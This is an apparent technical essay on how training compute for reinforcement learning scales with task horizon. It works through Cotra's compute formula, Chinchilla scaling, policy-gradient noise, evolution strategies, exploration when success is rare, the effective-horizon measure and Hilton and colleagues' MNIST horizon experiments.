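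Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found instead that every doubling of the parameters should come with a doubling of the training tokens. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points.

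The usual summary of their result is 20 tokens per parameter, which means setting α to 1 and K to 20 in Cotra's formula. The constants have to change together because K = 1,700 makes sense only with an exponent of 0.8. Changing only α to 1 would give 1,700 data points per parameter, 85 times too many.

| Parameters | Data points with 1,700 × P^0.8 | Data points with 20 × P | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
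| 3 × 10^9 (video-game model) | 6.5 × 10^10 | 6.0 × 10^10 | 0.9 times |
| 1.75 × 10^11 (GPT-3) | 1.7 × 10^12 | 3.5 × 10^12 | 2.1 times |
| 3 × 10^14 (transformative model) | 6.5 × 10^14 | 6.0 × 10^15 | 9.2 times |

The two rules give the same result at about 4.4 billion parameters, so the video-game estimate hardly changes. For the transformative model, compute rises about ninefold at every horizon, to 6 × 10^31 FLOP at one second and 1.9 × 10^39 FLOP at one year. The ratio between the two is still 32 million. Compute now grows with the square of the model's size, so a model ten times larger needs 100 times as much, up from 63 times.

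Hoffmann and colleagues showed how to get better performance from the same compute, so reaching a given level of performance should take less compute than before. The estimate rises only because P stays fixed at 3 × 10^14, a number based on the brain rather than on measurements of how well models of that size perform. If models trained on more data can match larger ones, as Chinchilla did, a transformative model might need fewer parameters than Cotra assumed. Under the proportional rule, if F falls along with P, a model one third the size would take one ninth of the compute, which would cancel almost the whole increase.

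The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also minimises only training compute. A comment under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's follow-up to her report, points out that the best division of training compute is not necessarily the cheapest overall. A developer who expects to run a model billions of times may prefer to train a smaller model on more text than the rule suggests, because each use then takes less compute.

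It is also uncertain whether the exponent of 1 holds outside language. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* calls Chinchilla the most careful large-scale measurement for language, but notes that exponents measured in other domains often differ widely and that many are probably wrong. In the discussion below it, its author says it is more than 50 per cent likely that the number of data points should grow in proportion to parameters. He argues that even then H would be hard to estimate, because measuring it for a new task would require many training runs with carefully chosen settings. Few organisations could carry these out, and the result would apply only to existing training methods.

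## Why delayed feedback makes the gradient noisier

Reinforcement learning gives one reason to expect data requirements to grow with the horizon, as Cotra assumed. When a reward arrives late, the training program can't isolate the action that earned it, so it credits many actions at once, and each action's credit also reflects random variation in the effects of the others. The gradient is still right on average, but it varies more from batch to batch, so training needs more data to average out the noise.

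### The policy gradient

The training program usually can't calculate how each parameter affects a reward, as it can with the loss in pretraining, because the reward comes from a game or a set of tests that it can only observe from outside. The policy gradient, which AlphaGo used in self-play, instead adjusts the probabilities of the actions that the network tried. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give a general form, in which the estimate from one episode is

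g = Σ Ψ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t).

The sum runs over the steps t of the episode. π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, a_t, in the situation s_t. ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable. Ψ_t is the credit for the action, which makes the action more probable if positive and less probable if negative.

Suppose a network with a single parameter presses button A or button B with equal probability. The reward is 101 for A and 100 for B, and ∇ log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the credit is the reward, pressing A gives an estimate of +50.5 and pressing B gives −50. The average is 0.25, which correctly favours A, but each estimate is off by about 50. If the program subtracts the average reward, 100.5, the credits become +0.5 and −0.5, and both buttons give an estimate of 0.25.

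The number it subtracts is called a baseline. A baseline doesn't change the gradient on average, as long as it doesn't depend on which action the network chose. Schulman and colleagues say that the variance is almost as low as possible when the credit equals the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the network's average behaviour in that situation. The program has to estimate the advantage from rewards.

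### How other actions add noise

Suppose a network labels 100 images in a row, gets about 90 per cent right, and receives only the total number correct as feedback. Its credit for the first label is the total minus a baseline of 90. Getting that label right adds one point to the total, but random variation in the other 99 labels has a standard deviation of about three points. The first label will therefore often get negative credit when it was right and positive credit when it was wrong.

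If the rewards arrive one at a time, the program can leave out earlier rewards when scoring an action, since the action can't have affected them. This removes about half of the noise variance on average, because the first label still picks up noise from the 99 later ones while the last picks up none. A better baseline can't remove the rest, because it can predict that the remaining labels will earn 89 points on average, but not whether they will earn 86 or 92.

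The same thing happens in language agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many turns. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and then takes dozens of correct actions, all of which get the same penalty as the mistake. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) examines the credit an action receives when an agent takes it in the same situation in several attempts. At the peak, more than 40 per cent of the resulting updates conflicted, and less than 20 per cent of the gradient remained after they cancelled out.

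### How fast the noise grows

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, worked out how gradient noise grows in a deliberately simple task. At every step the model faces a new situation, unrelated to anything before it, and immediately gets a reward for its action. An action has no effect on later steps, so any later reward that the program credits to it is noise.

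The program isn't told this. It credits each action with all the rewards that follow, reduced by the discount factor γ for each step of delay. Hilton and colleagues define the horizon length h by

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1).

At h = 1, γ is 0 and an action gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 100, γ is about 0.98. (For long horizons, h is about twice 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps in the horizons that OpenAI reported for its Dota program.)

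The baseline soon learns the average of the later rewards. What remains is their deviation from that average, ε. Because the rewards are independent, their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its discount:

Var(ε) = (γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) × Var(r) = ¼ (h + 1/h − 2) × Var(r),

where r is the reward for one step. Adding this noise to every action's credit gives Hilton and colleagues' Proposition 1, which says that the covariance of the policy gradient is approximately

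Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2).

The matrices Σ and Π describe how the gradient's components vary, and neither depends on h. Σ is the noise inherent in the task, which remains even if every action gets credit only for its own reward. Π is the noise from imperfect credit assignment. Hilton and colleagues give only a proof sketch, which assumes that separate networks choose the actions and predict the rewards.

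For a network with one parameter, Σ and Π are ordinary numbers, and the effect of the horizon depends on which is larger.

| h | h + 1/h − 2 | Variance if Σ = 1 and Π = 1 | Variance if Σ = 100 and Π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 108 |
| 100 | 98 | 99 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 998 | 999 | 1,098 |
| 10,000 | 9,998 | 9,999 | 10,098 |

When both are 1, raising the horizon from 1 to 100 multiplies the variance by 99, but when Σ is 100, the same change only doubles it. The variance becomes roughly proportional to h once the credit-assignment noise is much larger than the task's own noise. When Σ is 100, that takes a horizon of well over 1,000.

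Averaging over B independent samples divides the variance by B, so a batch c times larger exactly cancels a c-fold increase in variance. In the first case, if 1,000 steps per update are enough at a horizon of 1, then 99,000 steps per update give an equally reliable gradient at a horizon of 100. The number of updates stays the same, so the model processes 99 times as many steps in total.

The number of steps is therefore a constant plus a term proportional to h, whereas Cotra's formula makes it proportional to h alone. Hilton and colleagues also tested the prediction by training networks to label handwritten digits. They say that their result supports and refines her analysis, but that it is unclear whether the constant is ever negligible in realistic tasks of different horizon lengths. If it isn't, multiplying by the horizon overstates how much more compute a long horizon needs than a short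 one.

In this task the model never has to wait for a reward, because it gets one at every step. Training takes extra compute only because the program has no information about which reward belongs to which action. With that information, it could set h to 1 and avoid the extra compute.

The noise may grow faster in most tasks, because their steps aren't independent. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), the variance in the final results that follow the same action can grow exponentially with the horizon. If the score is either 0 or 1, its variance can't grow this way because it is never more than a quarter, but the signal can shrink exponentially, with much the same effect. If every later step has to go well, a good early action usually ends in failure anyway. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, finds that the number of samples needed to estimate an action's advantage is proportional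 to 1/P, where P is the chance that the rest of the task succeeds. If each remaining step has a 95 per cent chance of success, 1/P is 1.7 with ten steps left and 169 with a hundred, so a horizon ten times longer requires about a hundred times as many samples per estimate.

### Trading noise for bias

Discounting reduces the noise from distant rewards. This loses nothing in Hilton and colleagues' task, because distant rewards there contain no information about the action. When actions have lasting effects, however, discounting biases the gradient, making it wrong on average. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise, because more samples can overcome noise, while a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

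Another way to reduce noise is to use a value function, V(s), which is a learned prediction of the reward still to come from situation s. It can serve as the baseline, which causes no bias. It can also take the place of the later rewards, so that the credit for an action becomes

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

Suppose a chess program's value function predicts a 60 per cent chance of winning before the program's move and 45 per cent after the opponent's reply. With γ at 1, the move immediately gets a credit of −0.15, and luck in the rest of the game doesn't affect that credit. If the predictions are accurate, the credit is right on average. But if the value function always underrates sacrifices, the program will learn to avoid good ones, and playing more games with the same value function won't correct this.

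Schulman and colleagues' method, generalized advantage estimation, lets a developer choose how far to rely on the value function:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0, the credit is δ_t alone, which has little noise but depends heavily on the value function. At λ = 1, the predictions for later steps cancel out, leaving the actual discounted rewards minus V(s_t). This estimate has all the noise, but errors in the value function no longer cause bias. Hilton and colleagues set λ to 1 so that the program would credit every reward to all earlier actions. With λ at 0.95 instead, the variance of 99 in the first case above would fall to about 27, assuming the value function predicts the same average reward in every situation.

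A λ below 1 causes bias only if the value function is inaccurate, while a γ below 1 causes bias even if the value function is perfect. Consistent with this, Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

Schulman and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks. The best results for balancing a pole on a cart came with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a two-legged robot learning to run, the best ranges were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ. The robot's attempts could last 20 seconds, with time steps of 0.01 seconds, so a γ of 0.99 covers about one second of consequences. Multiplying it by a λ of 0.96 shortens this to about a fifth of a second, after which the credit depends mostly on the value function's predictions. The robot learned a stable gait from 5.8 days of simulated experience. When they set λ to 0, which replaces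 all the later rewards with predictions, they found that the bias was too large and performance was poor.

A value function also has to be learned, and Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic ESOpt* that its early predictions are unreliable if the only reward comes at the end. They argue that even a well-trained value function can't entirely remove the dependence on the horizon, because the policy gradient still adds up one term for every action. But a value function can make each term much less noisy, so the remaining dependence may be weak.

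### The gradient noise scale

A noisy gradient also changes how large a batch is worth using. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe this with the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is

B_noise = v / |G|².

Here v is the variance of the gradient from a single example, added up over all the parameters, and |G| is the length of the true gradient. If the batch is much smaller than B_noise, the estimate is mostly noise and a larger batch gives a much better update. If it is much larger, the estimate is already close to the true gradient and further examples are mostly wasted. The improvement from one update with a batch of size B is

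ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B),

where ΔL_max is the improvement that the true gradient would give. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half of the maximum. A batch a tenth as large achieves 9 per cent, and one ten times as large achieves 91 per cent.

In Hilton and colleagues' task, the true gradient doesn't depend on h, so the noise scale rises in step with the variance. The simplest possible version shows how much this matters at different stages of training. If a network always faces the same question, and chooses the right one of two answers with probability p, their derivation gives a noise scale of

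(1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p)) + ¼ (h + 1/h − 2).

Going from a horizon of 1 to a horizon of 100 raises the noise scale from 7 to 32 when the network is right 90 per cent of the time, and from 97 to 122 when it is right 99 per cent of the time. The increase is 25 in both cases, but it is proportionally smaller for the more accurate network. That network already needs a large batch because most of its attempts provide little information, even if each one gets exactly the right credit. The horizon multiplier for a single task can therefore change a lot during training.

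McCandlish and colleagues derived the noise scale using assumptions they call unfounded, such as a perfectly chosen step size. They then compared it with the largest efficient batch in full training runs, and the two usually agreed to within an order of magnitude. The largest efficient batch was about 20 images for a small network that learned to compress and reconstruct pictures of house numbers, and at least 10 million observations for the five-player version of Dota.

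McCandlish and colleagues expected long horizons and sparse rewards to raise the noise scale, and the Dota figure is consistent with that. But it isn't clean evidence that a longer horizon raises the noise scale. The noise scale was lower in a one-against-one version of the game, and they suspected the full game's greater variety of situations caused the difference. The full game also took too much compute for them to test a range of batch sizes, so the 10 million figure is a lower limit.

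A higher noise scale makes larger batches worth using, so developers can run the extra steps in parallel. The noise therefore increases the compute a training run uses more than the time it takes.

### Evolution strategies

The noise in Proposition 1 comes from dividing credit among actions. Evolution strategies avoid the division altogether. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method in which the program makes many copies of a network and adds a different set of small random changes to the parameters of each. Every copy then plays a whole episode. If F_i is the total reward of copy i, and σε_i is the set of changes to its parameters, the gradient estimate from n copies is

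g = (1/nσ) Σ F_i ε_i.

The parameters therefore move towards the changes that went with high rewards. The program never asks which action was responsible.

Salimans and colleagues compare the noise in gradient estimates from policy gradients and evolution strategies when any single action has little correlation with the final reward. For both methods, the variance of the estimate is roughly the variance of the reward multiplied by the variance of a second term. For policy gradients, this term is the sum of ∇ log π over all T steps of the episode, so its variance grows nearly in proportion to T. For evolution strategies, it is the random change to the parameters, which the program draws once per episode, so its variance doesn't depend on T.

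Longer episodes still take more compute with evolution strategies, because each copy has to play to the end to produce a single number. With the policy gradient, a longer episode takes more compute and also gives a noisier gradient. Together, these effects don't necessarily make total compute grow with the square of T, because the signal can grow too. If all the steps use the same skill, as in labelling images, a change that improves one step improves the others, so the true gradient for the whole episode is larger. If every step needs a different skill, the signal grows much less, and total compute can grow faster than in proportion to the horizon.

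How much extra data delayed feedback requires depends on the learning method as well as the task. Methods that compare whole networks can need almost no extra data. In the earlier example of a model that places bets, it took about 20,000 bets with each version to distinguish a winning rate of 50 per cent from one of 51. The number is the same if the model learns only its total winnings after every hundred bets, because the totals add up to the same final count. Cotra defined the effective horizon by this sort of comparison between two versions of a model, so by her definition the delay doesn't lengthen it. But a policy gradient that credits each total to all hundred bets would need far more data than one that credits each bet with its own result.

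The drawback of evolution strategies is that each episode provides information about only one random direction in which the parameters could change. Salimans and colleagues note that in the worst case, the number of updates needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They argue that in practice it depends on how many independent directions the problem has, which can be far fewer than the number of parameters. For example, duplicating every input to a simple model doubles its parameters without making the problem harder.

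In experiments by Salimans and colleagues, evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match the final performance of A3C, a standard policy-gradient method, on most Atari games. Each step took only about a third of the computation, because the method didn't have to calculate gradients through the network or train a value function. With about the same total compute, evolution strategies did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28. Atari is a favourable setting for the policy gradient, since they say discounting was critical to its success there. They recommend evolution strategies for tasks with many steps, actions that have long-lasting effects, and no good value function.

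*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters. It also found that the method tolerated delayed rewards better than established reinforcement-learning methods. Fine-tuning a pretrained model probably involves searching far fewer directions than the model has parameters, since the method should have failed if every parameter were a separate direction to search.

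Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon more directly by training a 4-billion-parameter model to solve Sudoku puzzles. The model could fill at most one cell per turn, so a puzzle with 15 empty cells took at least 15 turns. It got a reward only for a complete solution. With the same number of FLOP, evolution strategies and reinforcement learning did about equally well at 5 and 10 turns. At 15 turns, evolution strategies solved 12.5 percentage points more of the test puzzles than the best reinforcement-learning run.

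The direction of this result fits the theory, but the gap amounts to only four of the 32 test puzzles. Fifteen turns is also short for an agent. Zhang cites a programming setup in which agents averaged about 64. Zheng and colleagues found that the differences in reward between nearby versions of the model shrank as the puzzles got longer. Even if the noise of evolution strategies doesn't grow with the horizon, a weaker signal takes more episodes to detect.

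## When success is rare

In the task that Hilton and colleagues analysed, every step earned its own reward, so the model always had something to learn from. They left out tasks where it is hard to get any useful feedback. In those tasks, training compute can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps, and earns a reward only if every step is right. It succeeds in 35 per cent of attempts with 10 steps, 0.5 per cent with 50 and about 0.003 per cent with 100. One success therefore takes an average of about 3 attempts at 10 steps and 38,000 at 100. Each 100-step attempt is also ten times as long as a 10-step one, so the model processes about 130,000 times as many steps per success.

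An outcome reward (a single reward for the final result) gives the training program nothing to learn from if no attempt succeeds. If every reward is 0, the policy gradient's baseline soon becomes 0, and so does the gradient. Giving failures a reward of −1 wouldn't help, because the baseline would become −1 too. In a batch of 1,000 attempts, about 350 succeed when the task has 10 steps, but when it has 100 steps, 97 per cent of such batches contain no success.

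*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports a simulated task that took over 12 million attempts to produce a single success. If each step had a 0.9 chance of being right, a task of about 155 steps would succeed that rarely. An attempt that solves dozens of subproblems and fails at the last one scores zero, the same as an attempt that fails immediately.

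*h1* (2025) analyses a similar model, in which each step has its own probability of success. If training starts with no step certain to succeed or fail, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient is proportional to

N × α^T,

where N is the number of attempts in a batch, T is the number of steps and α is a number between 0 and 1. Keeping the ratio constant therefore takes exponentially more attempts as T grows.

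How severe this is depends on the model's error rate as well as the length of the task.

| Chance of getting each step right | Attempts per success, 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9 | 38,000 | 6 × 10^45 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

A model often succeeds at tasks no longer than its average run of steps between errors, which is about 10 steps at 90 per cent accuracy per step and 100 at 99 per cent. The need for exponentially more attempts as tasks get longer is therefore mainly a problem at the start of training. A model that reaches 99 per cent will succeed in more than a third of its attempts at 100-step tasks and can keep learning from those successes. For the same reason, it can help to start with short tasks and lengthen them gradually.

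Real steps are rarely independent. A programmer may notice a mistake when a test fails and fix it, and a model that can do the same will succeed more often than the table implies. But one early misunderstanding can ruin everything that follows.

Rare success also lengthens Cotra's effective horizon, the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to a model helps. Suppose a change raises the chance of getting each step right from 90 to 91 per cent. If the model gets feedback on every step, it takes about 6,900 steps with each version for the difference to reach two standard errors. With one all-or-nothing reward after 10 steps, it takes about 11,000 steps, or 1.6 times as many. With one after 100 steps, it takes about 15 million. Compute is still proportional to the effective horizon, as in Cotra's formula, but the effective horizon grows by a factor of about 1,300 when the task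 becomes ten times longer.

### The combination lock

The standard worst case is a problem called the combination lock. The version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) is a chain of states, or situations the program can be in. In each state, the program can take a good action, which leads to the next state, or a bad one, which leads to a dead end. The program gets a reward only if it takes the good action in the last state.

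A program that chooses at random opens a lock of T steps with probability 1/2^T, so it needs about 2^T episodes to succeed once. A 20-step lock takes about a million episodes, and a 100-step lock takes about 10^30.

Learning to predict rewards doesn't help until the program has found one. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) considers Q-learning, a method that learns to estimate the reward that should follow each action in each state. If the reward comes only after a full sequence of correct actions, estimates that start at zero stay there until the program happens to play that sequence.

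Success can be exponentially rare even if mistakes aren't fatal. *Curious Explorer* (2021) uses a chain in which one of four actions moves the player forward one step and the other three move it back one. If the player never had to restart, and stepping back from the first state left it there, choosing actions at random would take about 700 steps on average to get through a chain of 5 and about 10 billion to get through a chain of 20.

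The first lock takes exponentially long to open because the program chooses actions at random. A program could instead record which actions led to the dead end and try the other action next time. It would fail at most once per state, so it would open a 100-step lock within 101 episodes, or about 10,000 steps.

This works only because the program can recognise the dead end. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, consider a harder case in which exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward and nothing along the way shows which one. With A actions per step there are A^T sequences. They prove that for any learning algorithm, some problem of this size takes at least

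T × (A^T/2 − 1)

steps to solve with even odds, with A^T/2 rounded up. An ordinary bicycle lock is like this. With four dials of ten digits, a thief has to try 5,000 combinations for an even chance of opening it. If each dial clicked at the right digit, 40 tries would always be enough.

### Why fewer episodes don't remove the multiplier

Researchers have also asked how much a long horizon matters when a program explores deliberately. Jiang and Agarwal (2018) pointed out in *Open Problem* that people regard long horizons as very challenging, yet the best theoretical results hardly depended on the horizon. The two researchers suspected that technical assumptions were hiding the difficulty.

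They conjectured that in the worst case the number of episodes has to grow at least in proportion to

S × A × T / ε²,

where S is the number of states and ε is how far the learned policy (the rule for choosing actions) may fall short of the best one. They assumed that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, so that a longer episode can't earn more just by being longer. When T is 1, about S × A / ε² episodes are enough. The conjecture therefore implied that a horizon 100 times longer requires 100 times as many episodes.

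*Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved the conjecture. Its algorithm starts with a list of policies that is certain to include a nearly optimal one. It plays some of them and records what happened after each action in each state. To test another policy, it joins these recorded steps into an artificial episode, using each record only once per episode. It plays new episodes only when it runs out of records too often. The number of episodes needed grows only with powers of the logarithm of T.

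The algorithm needs exponential computing time, however, because it has to simulate every policy on the list. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found one that runs in polynomial time. It gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, so it seeks them out instead of finding them by chance. Apart from constants and logarithms, it needs

S × A / ε² + S² × A / ε

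episodes. The horizon appears only in the logarithms.

These results give the number of episodes, but training compute depends on the total number of steps, and each episode still has T steps. This example, which leaves out constants and logarithms, illustrates this with 10 states, 4 actions and an ε of 0.1.

| Steps per episode | Episodes under the conjecture | Total steps | Episodes with Zhang and colleagues' algorithm | Total steps |
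|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40,000 | 400,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 100 | 400,000 | 40 million | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 million | 4 billion | 8,000 | 8 million |

The total number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, as Cotra assumed, rather than with its square, as the conjecture implied. It can't grow more slowly in the worst case, because any algorithm needs at least about S × A / ε² episodes, however long they are.

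Wang and colleagues counted episodes because a longer episode provides more samples. This is also why the horizon matters so little in their results. If the program keeps returning to the same ten states, a 1,000-step episode gives it many samples of what each action does.

But this requires the environment to follow the same rules at every step. If the rules change between steps, each step has to be learned separately, and Zhang and colleagues note that the number of episodes must then depend on the horizon. Its leading term becomes proportional to T, so the total number of steps grows with T².

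The number of states also has to stay fixed as the horizon grows, but a combination lock of T steps has T + 2 states. With 100 steps and an ε of 0.5, the formula gives about 42,000 episodes, again without constants and logarithms. That number is far below 10^30, but it still grows roughly with the square of the lock's length. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the number of states is exponential in T, and the formula no longer rules out exponential growth in the number of episodes.

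Language models don't meet these assumptions. A language model's state includes all the text so far, so the model almost never returns to the same state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token texts. A neural network can learn without seeing every state because it treats similar texts alike, but the proofs require a table with a separate entry for each state. Wang and colleagues left open whether their result could extend to very large numbers of states.

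### How far ahead a random player has to look

Common training methods also explore mostly at random, which in theory can take exponentially many steps, yet they often work. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to explain when they do with a measure they call the effective horizon. It is roughly how many steps ahead a program has to search exhaustively if it judges everything further ahead by playing at random. Cotra's measure, by contrast, is an amount of data.

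They define it using a simple algorithm:

1. Try every possible sequence of the next k actions. After each one, play at random until the episode ends.
2. Repeat this m times for each sequence and average the total rewards.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, then do the same for the next step of the episode.

This takes T² × A^k × m steps in total, which they write as

T² × A^(H_eff), where H_eff = k + log_A(m).

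The effective horizon, H_eff, is the smallest value at which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. For example, suppose an environment has 4 actions and the algorithm only needs to look one step ahead and play 64 random continuations. Since 64 = 4^3, H_eff is 1 + 3 = 4. With 100 steps per episode, the algorithm then needs 2.56 million steps, while the worst case for an environment of that size is about 10^62 steps.

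The effective horizon distinguishes late rewards from rare ones. If only one sequence of actions earns anything, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If every correct action earns a point, it is short and barely depends on the episode's length. It stays equally short if the program receives all the points together at the end, because a random player that makes one more correct choice still gets a higher total on average. Similarly, a student can find out which habits help from their total exam mark alone, but may never find out anything if told only whether their paper was perfect.

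Longer episodes still require more training, even when the effective horizon is short. When all the points arrive at the end, the number of random continuations needed grows with the episode length T, so the algorithm's total grows roughly as T³. This is steeper than Cotra's linear relationship but far from exponential. Other algorithms may do better.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games, and 33 small grid worlds. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. To calculate the measure, they listed every state in each environment, up to tens of millions. They then trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and DQN, a form of Q-learning, for 5 million steps each. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

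In about two thirds of the environments, the best action for a player who would move at random afterwards was also the best action for a perfect player. In a maze, for instance, a step towards the exit helps even a player who will wander at random from there. PPO solved 80 of the 104 environments with this property and 15 of the 51 without it.

The effective horizon predicted PPO's results better than older measures did. The "planning window" in the table is how many steps of future reward a program has to consider to choose the best action.

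| Measure | Rank correlation with the steps PPO needed | Typical error in the number of steps | Correct predictions of whether PPO would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | factor of 7 × 10^10 | 63% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | factor of 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | factor of 31 | 86% |

For DQN, the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.74 and a typical error of a factor of 67, and its predictions of success were correct 86 per cent of the time. The percentages are somewhat inflated, because each measure used the cut-off that worked best on these same environments. Always predicting success would have been right 61 per cent of the time for PPO and 75 per cent for DQN. An error of a factor of 31 is also large for a compute estimate, and is small only compared with the worst case. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst case is about 10^25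 training steps, while PPO and DQN both solved it in under 1.5 million.

These environments had no randomness, so a program could solve them by memorising one sequence of actions. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a 25 per cent chance at each step that the environment would repeat the previous action. The original algorithm then solved only 26 of the 155 environments. Their new version, which trains a neural network to predict the results of random play, solved 69, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85 per cent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. However, it had more tuning than PPO and DQN, with separate settings for each environment.

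The theory behind the new version doesn't require a table of states. It assumes that the network can make accurate predictions in situations like those it trained on, which neural networks usually can, and that the effective horizon is short, which depends on the task. The experiments support both assumptions for many games, but don't show that either holds for a language model working on a long project.

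The effective horizon also depends on how the program plays before training. In 82 of the environments without randomness, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from a policy that had already learned from human play or a similar environment, and calculated the effective horizon using that policy instead of random play. The resulting measure predicted the change in training time well. Pretraining a language model can likewise make success common on a task that random tokens would essentially never solve. But nobody can list all the states of a language task, so the effective horizon can't yet be calculated for use in forecasts of training compute.

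## Measurements of the multiplier

In Cotra's formula, a horizon 100 times longer requires 100 times as much compute. A direct test would train the same networks on the same task at several horizons and measure how much more data the longer ones need. Among the main studies of how reinforcement learning scales, only Hilton and colleagues' does this. Park, Frans and colleagues also varied the horizon directly in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), but they measured how far performance fell, not how much extra training would restore it. The other studies either keep the horizon fixed or compare games that differ in many other ways.

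### Compute as a measure of performance

Game scores are an awkward measure of learning because a doubled score doesn't mean that the network has learned twice as much. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the player gets one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. Scoring 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but getting from there to 15 or 20 takes little more skill.

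Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute that any network in a family of similar networks needs to reach the same score. Suppose a medium-sized network needs 10^15 FLOP of training to average 15 points, and no other network in the family needs less. Every network that averages 15 points then has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, even if its own training took ten times as much.

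On this measure, learning followed a regular curve:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E).

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of steps of experience. The other symbols are fitted constants. The first term on the right is large when the network is too small, and the second is large when it has had too little experience. For a compute budget C, the best network size is

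N ∝ C^(1/(1 + α_N/α_E)).

The exponent determines how a developer should divide extra compute between a larger network and more experience. At an exponent of 0.5, the two grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models. The ratio α_N/α_E corresponds to α in Cotra's formula, so her value of 0.8 gives an exponent of 0.56.

The formula also has a coefficient, which determines how much experience a network of a given size needs. If the horizon works as Cotra assumed, it should change the coefficient but not the exponent.

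Hilton and colleagues fitted the curve in three settings. The first was three Procgen games (CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot), each in an easy and a hard mode. The second was a one-on-one version of Dota 2, with up to 83 billion steps of experience. The third was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that the network had to label. They varied the horizon only in the MNIST setting.

### Labelling digits at ten horizons

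The MNIST task fits the assumptions of Proposition 1. The network classifies a random digit at each step and immediately gets a reward of 1 for the right label or 0 for a wrong one. Hilton and colleagues varied the horizon h through the discount factor, using ten values of h from 1 to 256, corresponding to discount factors from 0 to about 0.992. They also started with larger batches at longer horizons to keep training stable. The networks ranged from 1/64 to 8 times a default size of about 4 million parameters, and each trained on about 34 million digits.

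Proposition 1 predicts that the number of digits needed should be a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon. Hilton and colleagues counted the digits each network needed to reach a failure rate of 1 per cent. The counts closely followed a straight line with an intercept, though the fit was worse at short horizons and for larger networks. At the shortest horizons, the count fell as the horizon grew. The theory does not explain this, and Hilton and colleagues suspected a poor choice of training settings, such as the learning-rate schedule.

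The intercept is large. Hilton and colleagues published the fitted constants for every horizon, which can be used to calculate how many training digits it takes before a network of a given size is the most efficient choice.

| Horizon | Digits for a network with 61,700 parameters | Digits for a network with 987,200 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 20 million |
| 16 | 13 million | 30 million |
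| 64 | 15 million | 47 million |
| 128 | 17 million | 52 million |
| 256 | 22 million | 95 million |

A horizon 256 times longer required only 2.2 times as much data for the smaller network and 4.8 times as much for the larger one. Multiplying the data requirement by 256 would have overstated the increase by a factor of more than 50 in both cases.

For the larger network, a straight line fitted to all ten horizons gives a multiplier of roughly 1.2 + 0.014h, where h is the horizon. The term that depends on the horizon is larger than the constant term when h is above about 90.

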